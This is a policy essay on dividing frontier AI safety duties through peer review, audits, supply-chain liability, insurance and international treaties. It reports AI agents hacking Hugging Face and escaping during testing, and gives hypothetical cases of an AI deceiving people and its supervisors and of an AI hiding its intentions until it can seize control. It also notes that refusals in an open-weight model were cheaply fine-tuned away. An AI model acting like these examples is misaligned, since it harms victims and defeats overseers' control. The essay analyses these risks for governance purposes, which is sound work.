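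In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees attributed INPO's success to the utilities' belief that another bad accident at any plant could close them all. The law reinforces this shared interest by requiring every reactor owner to contribute if an accident anywhere costs more than the responsible plant's insurance covers. Frontier AI developers share some of this risk. For example, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the whole industry came under pressure. But a developer might also gain customers from a rival's accident, and it has no duty to help pay for the damage.

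Most utilities then sold electricity in separate territories, so they could lend each other engineers and discuss mistakes without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and guard their training methods. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Elon Musk nevertheless wants the leading American developers and three or four Chinese ones to test each other's models before release, an arrangement similar to INPO's peer visits. This could work because testing a finished model reveals fewer secrets than visiting the team that trained it.

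INPO also had the backing of a regulator. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, had changed little. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's directors a damning assessment, and its two top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect after the NRC closed the reactors. No US regulator has comparable power over a frontier model.

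Nuclear plant owners must also carry insurance, but no frontier AI law in the US requires developers to insure against catastrophe, and insurers have little accident data to price policies. The AI industry's one clear advantage is its small number of leading developers, because six chief executives can agree more easily than the heads of dozens of utilities.

### Who writes the yardstick

INPO's inspectors could draw on years of experience with reactors, including the US Navy's, but AI auditors have much less experience to draw on. They also lack the standards that financial auditors have, one set for judging whether a company's accounts are correct and another for how to check them. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board to write the auditing standards for listed companies and inspect their auditors. The Illinois law borrows a phrase from accounting and requires AI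 audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet written an equivalent set for frontier AI safety.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a risk management framework for AI in 2023, and companies can already get certified under an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. The Transparency Coalition overlooks the ISO standard when it considers NIST's framework the only generally recognised one for AI. Both mainly concern how an organisation manages risk, and neither sets a limit on how much help an AI system may give with a weapon.

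Several organisations could fill the gap. California's working groups will develop standards for IVOs, and the three developers want their new authority to write standards for testing. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute offered to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, though it does not seek to make this mandatory. Companies have useful knowledge to contribute to all of these efforts, but if they also have the final say on the pass mark, the auditor will enforce a limit that the companies chose for themselves.

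Without a shared standard, auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. Suppose the model Larch gives dangerous help in 1 of every 100 attempts, and its developer promised only to "test for biological risks". The developer makes 20 attempts and finds nothing, which would happen about 82% of the time. One auditor confirms that the developer kept its promise. Another thinks the developer needed to make 500 attempts, which would miss the problem less than 1% of the time. If no rule sets the number of attempts, the developer can defend the first auditor's opinion and hire that firm again.

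A testing standard does not make anyone act on a bad result. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluation also needs channels for reporting failed checks, a duty to fix deficiencies and a clear division of responsibilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, arguing that its third-party audits depend on earlier steps the proposal does not state.

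The steps in the White House accord are also out of order. According to the dates Stan reports, the companies will hire auditors a month before their minimum internal standards are due. The planned authority for certifying auditors may not exist by then, so the companies will probably choose their first auditors without it.

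## The case for sharing duties along the supply chain and enforcing them by liability

An auditor who spends a month with Larch's developer learns little about the bank that uses the model to process payments, though the bank's decisions largely determine how much damage a mistake could do. Some lawyers and economists therefore want to divide the duties along the supply chain, the series of companies a model passes through before it reaches the people it affects. They would give each duty to whoever can prevent a particular harm most cheaply, and rely on courts and insurers to enforce it.

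The principle comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, meaning the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and no official has to identify the precaution in advance.

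Larch could send large payments to the wrong accounts, and it could help a customer make a pathogen. Suppose the developer could make payment errors rare by retraining the model for $30 million, while the bank could do the same by paying staff $2 million to approve large transfers. The bank should then bear the cost of the errors, because it would have little reason to hire the staff if the developer had to pay. Preventing help with pathogens is cheaper for the developer, which could filter out dangerous answers for $5 million, while 10,000 deployers building their own filters at $50,000 each would spend $500 million.

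One cheap precaution may not be enough to prevent irreversible harm. Suppose the developer's filter misses one dangerous request in 100, and companies that sell synthetic DNA independently miss one dangerous order in 100. An attacker would then get past both checks only once in 10,000 attempts. The second check can be well worth its cost, even if the first is cheaper.

### Safeguards at the point of use

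Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think many safeguards belong outside the model. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, they consider an attacker who uses a model to write phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. The text may look like ordinary marketing, because the danger is in the link or attachment the attacker adds later. The model doesn't receive the attachment, but an email provider can scan it. A model that refused all such requests would mostly frustrate honest marketers.

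Safeguards of this kind still work when the attacker uses an open-weight model that never refuses requests. But they depend on a competent intermediary between the attacker and the victim, such as a large email provider. Pathogens are harder to guard against. DNA suppliers can screen their orders, but an attacker needs to find only one that doesn't, and the next defence may be a vaccine that takes months to make.

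### How the EU divides the duties

The EU's AI Act already spreads duties along the supply chain. The heaviest duties outside model development apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that decides who gets a loan. Suppose a software company builds a loan-scoring product on Larch and sells it to the bank.

| Company | Role under the Act | Main duties in the supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| Larch's developer | Provider of the model | Document Larch's capabilities and limits for companies that build on it |
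| Software company | Provider of the system | Manage risks, test the product, make human oversight possible and write instructions |
| Bank | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the product, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it and warn the provider if it seems dangerous |

Because of the delay to the high-risk rules, the duties in the last two rows do not apply until December 2027.

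A company can also move from one role to another. Under Article 25, the bank would become the provider if it put its own name on the loan-scoring product, modified it substantially, or started using a general-purpose chatbot to score loans. The original provider would then lose its duties for that version. It would still have to share information and give technical access, unless it had clearly stated in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

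A company that modifies the model itself rarely takes over the developer's duties. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. For Larch, that would be about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Removing safeguards takes far less. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from the largest Llama 2 chat model, which Meta had released for download, on a budget of under $200. Someone who did this to a downloaded copy of Larch would stay far below the threshold, so the developer would keep its duties but have no control over the copy.

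### What downstream companies cannot fix

In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an analysis for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Brown (2023) sets out four principles for regulators dividing these duties. Regulators should consider what information each company can provide (transparency), who has the best reasons to address a risk (incentivisation), who can address it most effectively (efficacy), and how far contracts can settle who does what (accountability).

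Giving the duty to the developer is often more effective. If the bank uses Larch only by sending requests to the developer's servers, only the developer can change the model or its training data. Brown compares this with a 1916 case in which New York's highest court held that the carmaker Buick had to test the parts it bought from suppliers, because neither the dealer nor the driver could see how the company made its cars. But Brown also cites civil society groups that think deployers are better placed to organise human oversight and to test a system for a specific use, because they know where and how people will use it.

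Contracts can assign some duties, but a small company has little power to negotiate with a large developer. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, argues that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can barely test the model, let alone fix it. If so, the companies least able to prevent the harm have to pay for it.

It can also be hard to know who the cheapest avoider is. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that companies may keep risks secret for commercial reasons or may not know about them. Some risks arise only when several companies' technologies interact. Reed and colleagues would leave primary responsibility with the regulated company that uses the AI, such as a bank, but would also give other companies duties according to their knowledge, control, contribution to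 the risk and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft, which sells AI services to regulated companies, funded the research.

### A budget for irreversible actions

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) gives a detailed example from military AI of how to divide one duty. It proposes an "irreversibility budget" for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. Each action gets a score from 0, for something fully reversible such as reading a database, to 1, for something nobody can undo, such as transmitting an order to fire a weapon. The agent adds up the scores, and when the total reaches the budget, it must pause until a human authorises it to continue. This is meant to catch a series of small actions that each look harmless but together commit the operator to something permanent.

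The framework involves five kinds of actor, four of which have a task in running the budget.

| Actor | Task |
|---|---|
| Developers | Build the scoring and the running total into the agent |
| Procurement agencies | Verify that the scores are accurate and that the agent cannot bypass the limit |
| Commanders | Set the budget for each mission and decide whether to renew it |
| National regulators | Set minimum standards for how to score actions |
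| International bodies | None for the budget, though they set norms and receive anonymised incident data |

Duties broadly go to whoever has the knowledge and control to carry them out. Only the developer can build the counter, and only the commander knows what the mission is worth. The buyer checks the developer's work before paying, when the buyer has the most bargaining power.

In Sahoo's imagined mission, eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5 points and share a limit of 25. The individual budgets add up to 40, so the drones could reach the shared limit before any of them used up its own budget. A single drone could still take five completely irreversible actions before its budget made it pause, though a separate score that tracks how well humans control the drones would restrict it to reversible actions after the third. Even a pause after the first order to fire would come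 too late, so the most serious actions would also need individual approval.

Sahoo's framework is an untried proposal, and its scores and thresholds still need calibrating on real systems. A bank could use the same method for Larch, giving low scores to drafting a payment and high ones to sending it abroad.

### Paying for harm without proof of fault

Courts can enforce a division of duties by making companies pay when they fail in their duties. Under negligence law, a victim has to prove that the company did not take reasonable care, which is difficult when the developer holds the evidence. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it took reasonable care.

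The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends a form of strict liability to AI and other software, making manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, as Inside Privacy explains. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) adds that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money.

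According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December. Courts can order a company to present its evidence in an understandable form. They can also presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. About four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished changing their laws. Twelve other countries had published drafts, and the remaining twelve had not.

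Differences between national liability laws could matter a great deal for AI. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany is keeping this defence, while Finland will continue to exclude it. A developer in Germany could therefore argue that no known test would have found the flaw in its model.

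The directive also covers only products that have been put on the market or into service, and it exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It probably wouldn't cover an agent that escapes during testing and damages another company's systems. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents of this kind have intensified the European debate about liability for harm before commercial release.

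The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the European Parliament's debate in October 2026 over reviving it. The Dutch Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability act that covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member from Sweden, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But fines under the AI Act go to public authorities, so they don't compensate victims.

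### When the harm is larger than the company

Liability, like a company's fear for its own survival, deters only up to a limit, because the company cannot lose more than it has. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, the expected loss is $1 billion, but a company that can pay at most $10 billion faces only $10 million of it. Strict liability alone does not help, because it removes the victim's need to prove fault but does not increase the amount the company can pay.

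The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Weil gives the example of a system that deceives and coerces people into joining a clinical trial and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. It divides that $2 billion among the participants as punitive damages, so each receives an extra $20 million.

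The company can pay $2 billion, so the threat is credible. A developer that expects such awards has a reason to look for dangerous flaws that no regulator has listed. Weil argues that a jury would also know more than a regulator deciding in advance, because the jury would have seen how the system failed.

The award fully deters risky deployments only if near misses are common. If one risky deployment in ten led to a near miss, a developer facing a $2 billion award would pay $200 million on average for imposing a $2 billion risk. A court could raise the award to $20 billion to compensate, but a company that could pay only $10 billion would again be unable to cover the full amount.

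US law is also an obstacle. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that awards of ten or more times the actual harm would rarely be constitutional. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the harm. Weil thinks that state courts could change the malice or recklessness requirement but that legislation would be quicker and clearer.

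Legislators face pressure both to expand and to limit AI developers' liability. Writing in Noema, Weil compares frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, for which courts already impose strict liability, and the Future of Life Institute has drafted a model bill along these lines. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would instead limit lawsuits over disasters that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people, as long as the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, Sam Altman suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to a Politico report cited by Stanciuc.

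### Can liability make developers less careful?

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) prefers negligence to strict liability for catastrophic harm. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets choosing between three sets of precautions for a model that could cause $200 billion of damage. The last two columns of the table show the cost of the precautions plus the average loss, first for everyone and then for the developer alone.

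| Precautions | Price | Chance of disaster | Cost to everyone | Cost to the developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $0.4 billion | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer does best with the basic precautions, though society as a whole would be far better off with the comprehensive ones. Under negligence, the developer can avoid liability by taking reasonable care. If courts accepted the advanced precautions as reasonable, the developer would choose them over the basic ones, because it would spend $50 million on them and face no further liability.

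Ramakrishnan's figures do not support his expectation that a negligence rule would encourage the comprehensive precautions too. If courts required those precautions, the developer could spend $200 million on them and be safe from lawsuits, or choose the basic ones and accept an average cost of $60 million. Neither rule makes the comprehensive precautions worthwhile for a company that can lose only $5 billion.

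His other objection applies to every form of liability. A developer that investigates a danger creates records that a victim's lawyer can use to show that it knew of the danger. It may therefore prefer not to investigate, even though the public depends on developers to discover the risks of their models. A developer that expects to go bankrupt over one disaster also has little left to lose, and may take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

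Legislators could reduce these problems by linking liability to the other duties. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages against a developer that failed to investigate and disclose a harm, or never hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired such evaluators could be personally liable. Directors cannot pay for a catastrophe either, but they may worry more about losing their own savings than the company's money. Even so, Ramakrishnan concludes that developers need a legal duty to investigate and reduce risks in advance, with independent parties checking that they do.

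### Insurance and the nuclear cap

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not find an affordable policy, or persuade its investors to set aside enough money, could not deploy the model. The insurer would then have a reason to inspect the developer closely and charge it less if its safeguards were better. Weil accepts that this is partly regulation, because somebody has to measure the capabilities and set the amount of cover.

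Insurers have limits of their own. Suppose one covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims, totaling close to $100 million, every year. If the businesses all use Larch and a single flaw would affect them all at once, the average is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. An insurer also has a financial reason to prevent losses only up to its policy limit. For the 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss, $100 billion of cover would raise the amount at stake from $10 million to $100 million, which is still a tenth of the expected harm.

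Nuclear law deals with this by combining compulsory insurance with a cap on liability. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, plant owners must buy private insurance, currently $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more than that, each owner contributes up to about $166 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and these contributions came to about $16 billion in 2024. Beyond that, the industry owes nothing, and Congress has promised to consider what further compensation is necessary.

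The Act also channels the cost to the operator, whose insurance covers anyone a court holds liable, including suppliers. The main international nuclear conventions go further and make the operator alone liable. Victims then know who will pay without having to work out which company in the supply chain was at fault. However, a reactor designer has less financial reason to be careful, even if it could have prevented the accident more cheaply than the operator.

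Critics of the cap on nuclear liability call it a subsidy, because the public bears the cost of the worst accidents. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million a year for each reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the estimate in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. These estimates differ by a factor of about ten even though reactors had decades of operating records, so a jury will struggle to price the risk from a new AI model.

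Weil opposes a similar cap for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so liability there is mainly needed to compensate victims, whereas nobody knows how to make a highly capable AI system safe. In his view, developers should therefore keep a financial reason to find out. But unlimited liability would not give them the money to pay. Japanese law set no limit on the liability of Tepco, the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant, yet required only ¥120 billion of financial cover for the site. After the 2011 disaster, the government had to finance the compensation and take control of the company. By 2023 the government estimated the total cost at more than ¥23 trillion.

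### When no one is left to sue or pay

After Fukushima, a functioning state could lend Tepco the money for compensation, but the worst AI harms might leave no state able to do so. In his summary *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil observes that nobody can sue after human extinction or enslavement by AI. A disaster could also leave people alive but without working courts. Liability can deter such harms only through what developers expect to pay for smaller, earlier incidents.

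In the discussion below the summary, Weil accepts that the approach would work badly if developers expected few near misses, and that they might learn to prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the large ones. Larch's developer might, for example, stop the model from deceiving trial participants but leave it capable of deceiving its supervisors when more was at stake. An AI system that hid its intentions until it could seize control might produce no near misses.

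Courts would also not hold developers liable for some harms they indirectly help cause. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists used a modified version of its open-weight model to build a bioweapon. But if Chinese developers learned from Meta's model and caught up with the leading companies, and OpenAI then rushed out a dangerous system to stay ahead, no court would make Meta pay for the resulting harm. Weil therefore thinks open-weight releases may need direct regulation. Even a developer that faces full liability may also be unable to stop a hostile state's hackers from stealing its model weights.

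A victim in one country may also have no way to collect from a developer in another. A treaty under which countries, particularly the US and China, enforced each other's court judgments would help, but Weil concedes that it may not be feasible.

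## The case for international institutions

Regulators, auditors and courts lose most of their power outside their own countries, but a pathogen or a self-copying program from a country with weaker rules can spread across borders. Supporters of international institutions conclude that some duties must be assigned to international bodies rather than to individual states.

Suppose ten countries host frontier developers. Nine have strict rules that keep each country's chance of causing a global catastrophe to 0.1% a year. The tenth has relaxed its rules, and its chance is 2%. The total risk is about 2.9% a year. If the nine strict countries all halved their own risk, the total would fall only to 2.4%, but if the tenth matched their current 0.1%, it would fall to 1.0%. The nine therefore have more to gain from changing the tenth country's rules than from tightening their own.

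If nine countries regulate AI strictly, a tenth still has reasons to keep its rules lax. If it has 80 million people, about 1% of the world's population, it would suffer roughly 1% of the harm from a global catastrophe but keep most of the jobs and tax revenue from its developers. The other nine may then relax their own rules to stop companies from moving there. British MPs asked what prevents such a race to the bottom, and which international requirements should be mandatory, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026).

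The argument for international institutions applies mainly to classification, verification and correction. Countries need a common view of which models are dangerous, evidence that other countries enforce their rules, and a quick warning when something goes wrong. Developers can remain responsible for design, operation and evidence, just as the operator of a nuclear plant keeps prime responsibility for its safety. Existing treaties divide the remaining work in very different ways.

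### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to IAEA inspections. Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and declares it to the agency. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find, measure samples, and leave seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly enough for a first bomb. For separated plutonium, they aim to detect the loss within a month, because a state could turn it into a weapon within weeks.

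If inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency find a breach, the agency's director general tells its Board of Governors, which represents 35 countries. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

Both detection and response have failed at times. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The agency had concentrated on declared material, so in 1997 it introduced an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it. In North Korea, inspectors did detect the problem, and the Board reported the country to the Security Council in 1993, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

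The treaty also does not require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept safeguards, though all five have volunteered some civilian sites. A similar exemption would ruin an AI treaty, because inspectors who could not visit the US or China would miss most of the danger.

### Aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards for aircraft, pilots and airlines. National authorities, not ICAO, certify them, and other countries must recognise the certificates if these meet the minimum standards. Since 1999 ICAO has audited the national authorities, checking, for example, whether they have adequate laws and enough trained inspectors.

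In 2015 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) publicly warned that Thailand was not checking its airlines properly before certifying them. ICAO could not ground Thai aircraft, but Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017.

An AI version of aviation audits would examine regulators instead of models. There would be little to audit in the UK or the US federal government, which test models mainly by agreement with developers. The penalty would also be weaker than in aviation. A country can refuse an airline permission to land, and it could similarly bar a developer from selling access to Larch, but it could not easily keep out a model that people can download.

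### Space and the seabed

Some treaties make states responsible for what their companies do. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private operators, which require its "authorization and continuing supervision". A 1972 convention requires the state that launches an object to pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million.

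If the same rules covered AI, and Larch escaped from a test and damaged hospitals abroad, the hospitals' government could bring a claim against the developer's government. That government would then have a strong reason to supervise the developer.

The law on deep-sea mining is less strict. A company that wants to mine the seabed beyond national waters needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and a state to sponsor it. Nauru, a small Pacific island state, wanted to know how much a sponsor could owe after an accident. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said in an advisory opinion that a sponsoring state does not have to guarantee that the company obeys the rules, but must do its best to ensure that it does, a duty called due diligence. The state must have and enforce suitable laws, so a contract with the company is not enough. It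 must also take precautions when the science is uncertain and exercise more diligence when the activity is riskier.

The chamber applied the same standard to rich and poor states, because companies might otherwise look for "sponsoring States of convenience". But a state that has met its duties owes nothing, even if the company cannot pay for the damage. The chamber suggested that a trust fund could cover the uncompensated damage. No fund would be large enough to cover an irreversible AI disaster, so due diligence would have to focus mainly on preventing one.

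A company can also look for a state outside the treaty. The US has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, and in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters. The Metals Company, which had subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, applied for one within days.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it set up no body to inspect for violations. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit that the military was responsible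 until 1992.

Negotiators worked on an inspection system for biological weapons from 1995 until 2001, when the US rejected the draft because it thought inspections would expose secrets without catching cheats. Biology is hard to inspect because a vaccine laboratory uses much the same equipment as a weapons laboratory, and a small sample can grow into a large stock. AI models are hard to inspect for similar reasons.

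| System | Who checks | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | IAEA inspectors check states' declarations | Board reports the state to the Security Council |
| Civil aviation | ICAO audits states, which certify airlines | Other states restrict flights |
| Outer space | Each state supervises its own operators | Injured state claims compensation |
| Deep seabed | Seabed Authority and sponsoring state supervise the company | Authority can end the contract, and a careless state is liable |
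| Biological weapons | Nobody | Complaint to the Security Council |

The aviation approach best suits the testing and release of AI models, because national authorities do the detailed work and can adapt it to their own laws. For large training runs, where one country's secret run could endanger everyone, states would probably want something closer to nuclear inspections.

### What exists for AI

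The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to the think tank IISD. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments and others discuss cooperation and share good practice, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University.

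The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by UN panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio, also summarises research. The network of national AI safety institutes comes closer to verification. Nine countries and the EU launched it in 2024, without China, and its members run joint tests to compare their methods. But the network has no right of its own to examine a model, so it relies on its members' access.

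The Council of Europe's AI convention is the only one of these arrangements that could bind states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the US and the UK but not China. By October 2026 only the EU had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from the Council's member states, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, so at least three members still have to ratify. Even then, states would have broad discretion over how to implement it, according to Baroness Lloyd, a UK minister, whose remarks to the Lords are reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

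| Body | Nearest of the six duties | Power over a model like Larch |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Evidence, about AI in general | None |
| Global Dialogue | None, discussion only | None |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Evidence, about AI in general | None |
| Network of safety institutes | Verification, through shared methods | None of its own |
| Council of Europe convention | Risk management, through national law | None until in force, then only through states |

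No international body therefore holds any of the six duties for a particular model. The World Internet Conference found especially clear gaps in how countries share information about risks and practise for emergencies together. It proposes that countries coordinate their evaluations so that one can interpret and review another's results.

### Proposals for 2027 and beyond

The US and China took a modest first step in September 2026, when they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will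 work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A warning through the incident channel might give the other country time to disconnect vulnerable systems, but the channel relies on each government to report its own failures.

Burnham hopes the G20 countries will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit in November 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. The Prime Minister's Office says the AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before this year's summit in Miami. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027. A convention would normally bind the states that ratify it, whereas governments often use "compact" to mean a political promise.

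Burnham wants common international principles before any further British legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), though he accepts that governments may have to start on safeguards before the summit. This order is risky because, if the G20 fails to agree, Britain will have spent a year with neither an international agreement nor the legal powers the committee wants. A domestic law would also give British negotiators a working example to offer other countries.

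Researchers have proposed much stronger institutions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the network of safety institutes and the international AI summits could eventually lead to an International AI Agency, which would develop standards, share the benefits of AI and inspect data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty that would prohibit some AI work. If the treaty's technical body could not tell whether a data centre complied with the treaty, the operator would have to switch off its AI chips, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

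### What an AI inspector could observe

Plutonium is well suited to inspection because it is scarce, radioactive and hard to make in secret. Stealing it also reduces the stock, so inspectors can detect a theft by counting what remains. Counting would not reveal the theft of Larch's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original intact.

They could count chips. Suppose one AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training. Larch's 5 × 10^25 operations would then take about 16,000 chips running for 90 days. Only a few companies make such chips, and a building that holds that many needs a lot of electricity and cooling.

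| What nuclear inspectors use | Closest equivalent for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of nuclear material | Register of chips, compared with makers' sales records | Smuggled chips |
| Seals and cameras | Cameras on the chips and joint checks at the gates | Operators want to protect secrets |
| Checks on a plant's design | Checks for hidden rooms in a data centre | Very large number of buildings |
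| Measurements of enrichment | Power use, heat and network traffic | Permitted and forbidden work can look alike |
| Satellite images and samples from the environment | Satellite images and records from equipment suppliers | Small data centres are easy to miss |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several of these methods and adds that inspectors should question implausible explanations, such as a large AI company's claim that it spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. Whistleblowers could help where developers split their work among small data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of the gates as highly feasible and possible within two years. There is a precedent in arms control, where from 1988 American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and Soviet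 inspectors watched those of a factory in Utah.

The proposal for an International AI Agency suggests monitoring chips remotely and visiting to check a random sample for tampering, so inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If an operator had tampered with 1% of its chips, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it had tampered with only 0.1%, that chance would fall to about 26%, but the operator would also have far fewer chips for secret work.

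The number of chips needed for a dangerous model can fall quickly, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from year to year. If better methods cut the computing needed for a model like Larch by two-thirds every year, the number of chips required would fall from 16,000 to about 600 in three years. Inspectors would have to track ever smaller data centres. They also cannot tell whether a model is safe by counting chips, so somebody would still have to test it.

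### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that the US and China are rivals, and neither will accept limits that might help the other. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that Britain's plan needs both countries. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Burnham called for global standards at the UN in September, hours after Trump had promised there to resist attempts to rein in AI.

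In a Lords debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, a speaker argued that countries had reached agreements in equally dangerous times, such as a nuclear treaty in the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s. These examples show that rivals can cooperate, but they make the case for an AI agreement look stronger than it is. The superpowers had more missiles than they needed and made no money from them. And in 2019 the US left its 1987 missile treaty with Moscow after accusing Russia of cheating. An agreement on AI is more likely to last if it starts with harms that neither side wants, such as an AI system escaping human control.

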